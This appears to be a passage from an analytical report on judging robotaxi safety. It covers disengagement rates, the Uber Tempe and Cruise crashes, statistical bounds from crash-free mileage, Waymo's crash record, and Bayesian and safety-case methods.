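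### Forecasting disengagements

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, built the most elaborate statistical model of the reports. They used the dates of disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. In the model, the disengagement rate of car *i* on day *t* is

λ*ᵢ*(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × *xᵢ*(*t*),

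where *xᵢ*(*t*) is the distance that car drove on the day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(*t*) is the fleet's underlying rate per thousand miles. The researchers fitted several curves for λ₀ to see whether each fleet was improving.

Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 per thousand miles to about 0.05, and Cruise's from 0.2 to about 0.05. Pony.ai's appeared to fall from 10 to 0.1, but all of its early events came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's stayed flat at about 0.6. The researchers also checked whether some cars in a fleet consistently had more disengagements than others, and found almost no sign that any did.

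The model describes the trend in disengagements well, but Hong and colleagues assume that the disengagement rate is a proxy for reliability and do not check it against crashes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains why a good trend may still mislead. Its researchers had earlier used similar models to forecast Waymo's disengagements over 51 months of data. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but warn against using them to judge safety, because a company keeps changing its software and any update can make the car worse. The forecast cannot reflect the change until the car has driven on the new software and failures begin to appear.

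Combining the figures from Hong and colleagues with those from Song and colleagues allows a crude comparison of the four companies.

| Company | Disengagements per million test miles, Dec 2017 to Nov 2019 | Crashes per million test miles, 2015 to 2019 | Number of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 83 | 15 | 63 |
| Cruise | 120 | 67 | 95 |
| Pony.ai | 225 | 10 | 2 |
| Zoox | 593 | 40 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the two rates is exactly zero. This is weak evidence against a link because it covers only four companies, and the numbers for Pony.ai and Zoox are tiny. Pony.ai's two crashes are compatible with any true rate from about 1 to 37 crashes per million miles. The gap between Waymo and Cruise is too large to be chance, but Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco and Waymo mainly in quieter places to the south. In 92% of the 168 crashes, someone else hit the test car, which happens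 more often in heavy traffic.

### From test rates to driverless crashes

No published study appears to have tested whether a company's disengagement rate predicts the later crash rate of its driverless cars. Such a test would be difficult because very few companies have driven enough driverless miles to establish a crash rate.

The closest substitute is to compare the published disengagement rates with the driverless crashes that Chen and Shladover counted in San Francisco. They counted Cruise's crashes from March 2022 and Waymo's from September 2022, both to August 2023.

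| | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement, 2021 | about 8,000 | about 41,700 |
| Miles per disengagement, 2022 | about 17,000 | about 95,900 |
| Driverless miles in San Francisco | 994,842 | 727,066 |
| Driverless crashes | 14 | 44 |
| Driverless crashes per million miles | 14.1 | 60.5 |

Cruise's driverless cars crashed 4.3 times as often as Waymo's, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 7.9. A forecaster who trusted disengagement rates would have expected Cruise to do better. Both fleets were in the same city, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the four-company comparison.

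Chen and Shladover caution that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. The federal order required both companies to report even trivial contacts, and the crash rates don't account for fault. Only two of Cruise's 44 crashes involved a reported injury, and none of Waymo's 14 did. Still, this is the only such comparison available for that period, and the disengagement rates ranked the two companies in the wrong order.

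### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

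Forbes reported in December 2017 that Uber's cars had passed two million autonomous miles. They had driven the route on which Herzberg died, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times. The test driver had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the test car hit a bent bollard. In another, the driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the remaining two, passing pedestrians vandalized stationary test cars.

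Uber's rate of interventions looked much worse. Five days after the crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo's 2017 figure in California was 5,595 miles. Waymo's figure covered only reportable takeovers, but even at Uber's target, the two rates would have matched only if one in 430 of Uber's interventions had been reportable. The difference in counting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

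The car's data show that it was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, a few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
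| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The test driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected her early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded her previous positions. It therefore treated her each time as a new object with no history of movement, and did not recognize that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

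Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. During the delay, the system checked the hazard or the driver took over. If the car could still avoid a crash within set limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it would brake. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

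Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active and sensors working ideally. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

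That left the test driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) notes that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one, while Cruise still used two.

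Of the records available, the intervention rate was the clearest warning. A car that needed help every 13 miles or so could not safely go far with an inattentive driver. But the public learned of that figure only after Herzberg's death, because Arizona had no equivalent of California's disengagement reports. The mileage, the 50,000 trips around the loop and the crash log, in which many of the mistakes were other people's, were all reassuring. The car's fault monitoring reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, even though the software repeatedly misclassified Herzberg.

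Even a good intervention rate would have been poor evidence that the testing was safe, because it counts only the mistakes that drivers catch. Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and its drivers catch 99% of them, so they intervene 990 times and miss ten mistakes. The software then improves tenfold, to 100 mistakes per million miles, but the drivers get bored and catch only 90%. Interventions fall by a factor of eleven, to 90, but the drivers still miss ten mistakes.

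*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* makes this argument in general terms, saying that better software probably makes test drivers slower to notice trouble and more willing to trust the car. Dixit and colleagues found some evidence for this in the California data, where drivers took longer to respond to a disengagement as a company's autonomous mileage grew. Once a company removes the driver, all 100 mistakes in the example count, and the drop from 1,000 is a real improvement. An honestly reported intervention rate may therefore be a better guide to the safety of the future driverless car than to the danger of testing it.

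The record most relevant to this crash was the video from a camera facing the driver. Uber could have reviewed it at any time but, according to the NTSB, rarely did. The company had given the driver an award for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### Cruise before October 2023

Cruise's record was far better than Uber's. *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, a blog post by the chip designer EnSilica, reports that Cruise had nine disengagements in 863,111 miles in 2022, eight of them to avoid accidents that other drivers would have caused. That is one disengagement every 95,900 miles (95% interval about 50,500 to 210,000). Cruise also drove about 546,000 driverless test miles in California that year, and by autumn 2023 it was advertising a total of more than five million driverless miles.

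Cruise also claimed directly that its cars were safer than human drivers. According to Chen and Shladover, it announced that they had 65% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. The comparison relied on an estimate that human drivers crash once every 15,414 miles, or about 65 times per million. Chen and Shladover found that Uber's human drivers had reported 15.5 crashes per million miles in the city in 2020. They suspect that Cruise's benchmark counted some crashes twice and used too high a rate for San Francisco as a whole. Uber's figure may be too low, because drivers probably fail to report some minor crashes. Still, whether Cruise looks safer than human drivers depends on the benchmark. Chen and Shladover's data give it 60.5 crashes per million miles, slightly below Cruise's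 estimate for human drivers and about four times Uber's figure.

Incidents on the street reflected less well on Cruise. In January 2023, firefighters smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it driving over their hoses. In March, another Cruise car rear-ended a jointed city bus after misjudging how the bus would move, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. By August, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged more than 50 cases that year in which a driverless Cruise or Waymo car interfered with its work.

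On 10 August, the CPUC nevertheless voted 3 to 1 to let both companies sell driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the street in the North Beach district. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated.

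### 2 October 2023

Cruise, the DMV and two firms that Cruise's side hired, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, all later published accounts of the crash that ended the service. They agree on the main events:

1. At about half past nine in the evening, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal.
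2. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Its driver fled.
3. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and ran over her, then stopped.
4. Its collision software misread the impact as one to the side of the car. After a minor side impact, the car's programming told it to leave the traffic lane.
5. It drove off to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 mph and stopped again.

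She survived with severe injuries. The Cruise car is easier to blame for the dragging than for the first impact, which the Nissan caused. Exponent found that a camera on the side of the car had her legs in view until the final stop, but the software did not keep track of them. It also concluded that an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

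In November, Cruise filed a software recall covering 950 cars and told NHTSA that without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that estimate is right, the expected number of such crashes was between 0.05 and 0.5 in the fleet's five million driverless miles, and below 0.1 in the 863,111 miles behind its celebrated disengagement rate. Even an honest count from either period would probably not have revealed the problem. Test drivers would also have tended to mask it, because a driver who has just felt the car hit someone is likely to take over before it can pull away.

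This failure was therefore almost impossible to forecast from rates. The incidents at fire scenes showed that the cars could respond badly to unusual situations, but a forecaster in September could not have used an incident with a fire hose to predict one with a trapped pedestrian.

In early November, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had been intervening remotely to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, another number that the disengagement reports had left out. Vogt, by then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time in complex city driving. Cruise added that cars often sent requests for help in advance and then resolved the situation by themselves.

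The two figures show how much help a driverless car can receive without adding to its disengagement count. Having only a few miles between requests for help does not make the figure of 95,900 miles per disengagement false, since a car that asks someone to confirm its route past a double-parked van may be in no danger.

### The failure to disclose

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

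According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's representatives did not mention it and instead relied on a video to show it, but they had trouble with their internet connection. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and received the full video ten days later. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found no plan to deceive them.

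Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over those reports. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000 fine.

The end of Cruise's service isn't a good measure of how dangerous its cars were, because it partly reflects what the company did after the crash. The car would have dragged the woman even if Cruise had told regulators everything within the hour, but the DMV might have responded to a single, fully reported crash with only a recall and a smaller fleet.

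The concealment matters more for the records because companies write their own crash reports. In this case, the reports would have described a collision caused by another driver and left out what the robotaxi did next. Anyone calculating crash rates would have counted one crash whether or not they included that information.

### Two bad outcomes and Waymo's good one

People study Uber and Cruise because of how their programmes ended, and two cases chosen for their outcome can't show how often a given record misleads. A fair test would follow every company that had a disengagement rate at a given date, including those whose later driving attracted no attention. Cruise's case disproves the claim that a low disengagement rate guarantees safe driverless service, but it doesn't show that such a rate is worthless. Uber's case suggests that the rate is informative, since the company's poor intervention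 rate came before a death.

Waymo is a counterexample to Cruise. It reported some of the lowest disengagement rates in California from the beginning, and its driverless cars later had a low crash rate. Taken alone, its history is what one would expect if disengagement rates predicted crashes well.

Its support for the disengagement rate depends on the year chosen, though. Waymo led the table for 2020 but fell far behind Cruise in 2021 and 2022, when it was preparing and starting its driverless service in San Francisco. Anyone using the latest figures in early 2023 to pick the safer of the two would have picked Cruise.

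Disengagement rates may still separate the leading companies from those far behind. Uber's 13 miles per disengagement and Waymo's 5,595 plausibly described systems at very different stages, despite any differences in counting. But nobody can check this against driverless crash rates, because companies whose cars need help every few miles don't run them without a driver. Almost all the fleets with driverless crash rates belong to companies with the best disengagement rates, and among those companies, differences in how they count and where they drive can easily outweigh differences in how well their cars drive.

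## What miles without a serious crash can prove

By the end of 2017 Uber's cars had driven two million autonomous miles without killing anyone, and by autumn 2023 Cruise was advertising five million driverless miles. But deaths on American roads are rare, with about one for every 92 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet with ten times that death rate would still have had a better than even chance of driving five million miles without a death.

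### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet has serious crashes at random, at a steady rate of *F* per mile. The number of crashes in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is exp(−*Fn*). A long clean record is unlikely if *F* is high, so it counts against high values of *F*. To rule out a given rate with confidence *C*, the fleet has to drive far enough that the chance of a clean record at that rate falls to 1 − *C*:

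exp(−*Fn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. To show that its crash rate is below a given level, a fleet therefore needs to drive about three times the average distance between crashes at that level without a crash. This also means that *n* crash-free miles put an upper limit of 3/*n* per mile on the crash rate. Cruise's five million miles would limit its death rate to 60 per 100 million miles, 55 times the national figure. Uber's two million miles would limit its death rate to 150 per 100 million.

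A fleet whose true rate was exactly *F* would pass this test one time in twenty. The probability that a fleet which passes is safer than *F* also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

### Kalra and Paddock's estimates

The best-known application of the bound is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, a US research organization. Using the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their own rate was no higher. They derived the formula from the binomial distribution, treating each mile as a trial that the car passes or fails, but at rates this low the answer is the same. The distance is 423 million miles at 99% confidence and 64 million at 50%, a level that the car industry sometimes uses for components.

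A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. When the report appeared, Google had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles since 2009.

The 275 million miles figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet that has some fatal crashes would have to drive to estimate its death rate. The 95% margin of error on a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96/√*x* of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

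To show that a fleet with death rate λ is safer than human drivers with death rate *H*, the distance is

*n* = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ)]².

The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers has to drive 11 billion miles to have that chance. Without the 0.842, the requirement drops to 5 billion miles, but the same fleet would fail half the time.

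| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

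Small improvements take enormous distances to prove, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock note that a regulator could instead require only that the fleet be no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If the limit were 10% worse, a fleet that is actually 20% better would need about 5 billion miles to show it meets that standard, compared with 11 billion to show it is better than human drivers.

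Proving a large improvement takes much less driving than proving a small one, though more than this formula gives. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE, objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million. The objection doesn't affect the 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, and the normal distribution works well for counts of that size.

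### Waymo's 271.3 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five cities. At its pace that spring, it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million within a week. But that figure applies to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, so the number has to come from news reports and federal filings. They show at least two by June 2026:

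- In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban, reporting for NBC Bay Area, describes it as the first fatal US collision involving a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat.
- In September 2025 a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcycle struck it from behind. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.

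A third death occurred in August 2026, when an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). This death falls after the June cut-off and outside the five cities. The total number of deaths in those cities is probably no higher than three, because Waymo's published rates for crashes involving serious injury or death imply only three such crashes.

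The bound can allow for crashes. With *k* of them, the 3 in the formula becomes the value of *m* that solves

exp(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*ᵏ/*k*!) = 0.05.

The solution is 4.7 for one crash, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles therefore put the upper limit on the rate at 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate. The best estimate is 0.74, about a third below the national rate, but the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the fleet could be far less deadly than human drivers or more than twice as deadly. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths. It would need a total of 578 million miles with two fatal crashes, or 711 million with three, to rule out a rate as high as the national one.

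The 1.09 figure is a rough benchmark here because it measures deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and it includes every kind of road and vehicle.

Excluding these crashes on the grounds that other people caused them would bring Waymo's total to zero, but the same rule would have to apply to human drivers, many of whom are also blameless in the fatal crashes they are involved in. If half were blameless (a made-up share for illustration), the human rate would fall by half, and the distance needed without a crash would double to 550 million miles.

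### Serious injuries in Atlanta and Austin

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a record of them becomes informative sooner. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report shows that anyone involved died or had an incapacitating injury. It reports no such crashes in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles, and lists each city as a 100% reduction from the human benchmark. It estimates that benchmark from police reports and traffic data for the same areas. The last three columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's miles and benchmarks.

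| City | Rider-only miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Serious crashes expected at that rate | Chance of none | 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 10.1 | Under 0.01% | 0.045 |

The Atlanta record is weak evidence. A fleet that crashed as often as local drivers would have had no serious crashes there about one time in seven, and the upper limit is well above the benchmark. The Los Angeles record is stronger evidence, because a human-level fleet would almost certainly have had several serious crashes over that distance.

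Austin's result is borderline, because its upper limit is below the benchmark only when the whole 5% risk of error is put on one side, as the zero-failure bound does. A conventional two-sided 95% interval replaces the 3 in the formula with 3.7, which raises Austin's limit to 0.175, level with the benchmark. Austin is also one of five cities in Waymo's published table. If the fleet were only as safe as local drivers in all five, there would be roughly a 13% chance of a result this good in at least one city.

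The zeros may be provisional too, since Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report before publication. A small fleet's clean record can also end quickly, as may have happened in Atlanta in October 2026, when a fast-moving car hit an SUV, crossed the road and struck a stationary Waymo. Waymo reported in its federal filing, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, that two people in the car that caused the crash alleged serious injuries. Without a serious crash, Waymo would have needed 13.6 million miles in Atlanta to get below the benchmark. It will need 21.6 million if the police report confirms an incapacitating injury.

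### When the bound fails

The formula treats the crash rate as constant, but companies keep changing their software. Waymo pools the miles from every software and hardware version because splitting them up would leave too few for a useful comparison. It also says that studies of automatic emergency braking group different manufacturers' systems, and that most of its own miles are recent. Understanding AI's total of 127 million miles in September 2025 supports the claim about recent miles, since more than half of the 271.3 million came in the following nine months.

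Pooling miles across versions is reasonable for measuring the whole programme's record so far, but less helpful for predicting how the next version will drive. At 3.9 million miles a week, a version used for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles. If it had no fatal crash over that distance, we could conclude only that its fatal crash rate was no more than 13 per 100 million miles, nearly 12 times the national death rate. A bad update could therefore be released and replaced while the cumulative record still looked excellent.

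Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about the updated system, since much of the system usually stays the same. But the formula has no term for how much those miles should count, so engineers have to judge that themselves.

Crashes also have to be independent, and they aren't if one fault can affect many cars at once. Understanding AI reports that Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan in April 2026, and that several crashes seem to have followed. If every serious fault in a fleet causes ten crashes, a clean record puts an upper limit on the fault rate, and the limit on the crash rate is ten times as high. The fleet then needs ten times the miles to bring that limit back down.

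Finally, future driving has to resemble past driving. The crash rate can differ between a quiet suburb and a city centre at midnight, as long as the fleet keeps driving in both in the same proportions. A new kind of driving breaks that condition. Waymo says that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. With no miles in snow, *n* is zero, and the record puts no limit on the crash rate in snow.

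A car can also leave its approved roads by mistake. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo's record on city streets was little help in predicting how it would behave on a freeway.

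### Situations too rare to appear in the record

A fleet could drive perfectly except in one situation, which arises on average once every ten million miles and in which it always has a serious crash. Over 8.6 million miles, the distance Waymo has driven in Atlanta, such a fleet would have a 42% chance of having no serious crashes. The zero-failure bound would hold, since the fleet's true rate of 0.1 serious crashes per million miles is well below the limit of 0.35, even though anyone in the car when the situation arises would be in a crash.

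Over 271 million miles, one such flaw would cause about 27 crashes, and the company could presumably fix it after the first few. The same overall risk is harder to reduce if it comes from a thousand different situations, each arising once every ten billion miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet would have had about ten crashes, nearly all with different causes. If the company fixed all ten, 990 situations would remain and the crash rate would have fallen by only 1%. Philip Koopman calls this pattern a "heavy tail", meaning that individually very rare events add up to a large share of the risk.

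A heavy tail of rare situations doesn't bias the average crash rate, because those situations appear in the record in proportion to how often they occur. But it undermines the inference that a system is safe because its developers have fixed everything that has gone wrong so far. It also makes a record harder to apply to a new place, where the rare situations may be different.

Waymo argues that a fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly encounters hard cases, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and could not have such low crash rates if it handled them badly. This argument is persuasive for situations that occur every hundred thousand miles or so, but weak for those that occur once in a billion miles.

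Autonomous vehicles also crash in ordinary situations, not only rare ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Common failures dominate the early record. As developers remove them, rare failures should make up a growing share of those that remain.

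### Combining miles with prior evidence

Bayesian inference can use evidence from outside the mileage record. It starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned to possible crash rates before the fleet drove, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But nobody can honestly specify a complete prior for a new kind of driver, and an optimistic one can produce almost any answer.

Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed a more cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor specifies only the prior probability θ that the crash rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then fills in the rest of the prior in the way least favourable to the fleet.

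Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the rate is below *p*, which is higher than ε. If the target has been met, the least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly ε, where a clean record is least likely. If it has not been met, the least favourable assumption is that the rate is just above *p*, because such a fleet fails the requirement but is as likely as any failing fleet to have a clean record. After *n* clean miles, the probability that the rate is below *p* is therefore at least

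θ exp(−ε*n*) / [θ exp(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*pn*)].

The national death rate, *p*, is 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the target, ε, is set at a tenth of that. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the fleet meets the target needs 300 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the national rate.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the national one | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the national one |
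|---|---|
| 1% | 769 million |
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

A prior confidence (θ) of 10% rises to only 62% after Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If θ is zero, it stays at zero however far the fleet drives, so under this method mileage can only strengthen an existing case for safety.

Once a fleet has had a crash, the least favourable assumption is that, if it meets its target, its crash rate is almost zero. A crash would be nearly impossible at that rate, so the assessor's confidence that the fleet meets its target collapses unless the prior also includes a lowest plausible rate. Waymo has had two or three fatal crashes, so an assessor would have to supply and defend that lowest rate as well.

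### Where prior confidence can come from

One source is a driving test. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, propose a two-part assessment that an outside body could run without knowing how the car's software works. The first part resembles a human licence test. The car faces set situations, such as following another vehicle or being cut off by one, at several levels of risk. In the riskiest versions, the other road users deliberately make trouble. The result of each run is either a crash or no crash.

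The second part estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic modelled on real driving. Dangerous events are as rare in realistic simulation as on the road, so the researchers use importance sampling, which makes these events more common and then adjusts the crash rate to compensate. If a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every million encounters and the car crashes in 5% of cut-ins, an ordinary simulation would need 20 million encounters, on average, to produce one crash. If the test makes the cut-in 10,000 times as common, a million encounters contain about 10,000 cut-ins and 500 crashes. Counting each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash gives the correct rate of 0.05 per million encounters.

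This can reveal failures that nobody thought to put in the licence test, but only if the simulated traffic includes the conditions that cause them. If the traffic model contains no flooded underpasses, for example, reweighting can't show how the car behaves in one. A companion paper tests the method on an open-source Level 4 system, so its results don't show how any of the large robotaxi fleets would score.

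Simulations of past fatal crashes are another source of evidence. Waymo reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative because Waymo designs its cars not to speed and software can't be drunk, so replacing the driver at fault removes the cause of many fatal crashes however well the system drives. Neither result covers mistakes that people don't make. Cruise's car dragged a woman because its software misinterpreted the crash it had just been in, and replaying crashes between human drivers would not have revealed that fault.

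A safety case brings such evidence together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. A company using them starts with a broad claim, such as that the system is adequately safe, and divides it into claims narrow enough for evidence to support or refute directly. The company also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

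The templates ask assessors to look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might fail. A defeater can be evidence that the claim is false, or it can only weaken the support for it. For example, a company might cite 300 million clean miles to claim that a new software version has a lower death rate than human drivers. A run of fatal crashes after the update would be evidence against the claim. If the old version drove 290 million of those miles, the claim could still be true but would be largely unsupported, and the company would need other evidence, such as tests comparing the two versions. One of the templates deals with changes to a system over time.

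A good safety case could in principle supply the θ in the Bayesian formula, but there is no agreed way to turn claims and test results into a probability. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence this way as "very much a research topic", and expect assessors in many cases to settle for a verdict in words, such as "adequate".

### The developers' reply

Waymo says it decides whether to release each version by testing the vehicle, its driving and its operations against set criteria, and that it uses a safety case to assess whether this process is sound. It describes its crash statistics as a check made after deployment, and does not claim that its miles alone prove its cars ready. It uses the crash record as evidence for the process. If versions approved this way have had few serious crashes, the next approval deserves more trust.

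This is a sensible way to handle changing software, because it bases confidence in a new version on the method of approval rather than on the old code. It works best for failures common enough that they would have already appeared if the process had missed them. Outsiders also have trouble judging the process because, as Liu and colleagues complain, the details of companies' testing are largely inaccessible.

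Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo cites RAND research that found deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That argument holds only if the cars are safer than people when deployment begins, which a new entrant can't establish from its mileage.

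California's permit system requires 50,000 miles for a testing phase. If a company has no serious crash in those miles, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate is still 60 per million miles, almost 300 times the benchmark for human drivers in Waymo's cities. At that stage, nearly all the evidence that the cars are safe has to come from the safety case.

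## How robotaxi crash rates are compared with those of human drivers

Waymo's record includes too few deaths to support many conclusions about fatal crashes. But in 271.3 million rider-only miles, the fleet had about 180 crashes with a reported injury, enough to calculate an injury-crash rate with a fairly narrow margin of error. Most of the disputes are about which human benchmark researchers should compare that rate with.

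### From federal filings to a crash rate

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS researchers, makes one such comparison using Waymo's published mileage and the researchers' own reading of the crash reports. It starts with every report that companies filed on Level 4 vehicles under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024.

| Stage | Number left |
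|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the system driving | 736 |
| Police-reportable, or possibly so | 159 |
| Of these, Waymo's cars | 89 |
| Of these, Waymo's cars with no human driver | 64 |

The first filter removed duplicates and updates. General Motors and Cruise, for example, had both reported the same Cruise crashes. The second filter removed incidents in places such as parking garages, incidents with a person driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

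Most of the remaining 736 crashes were trivial, because until June 2025 the order covered any physical contact. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but usually excluded those after which someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they kept the doubtful cases in the count.

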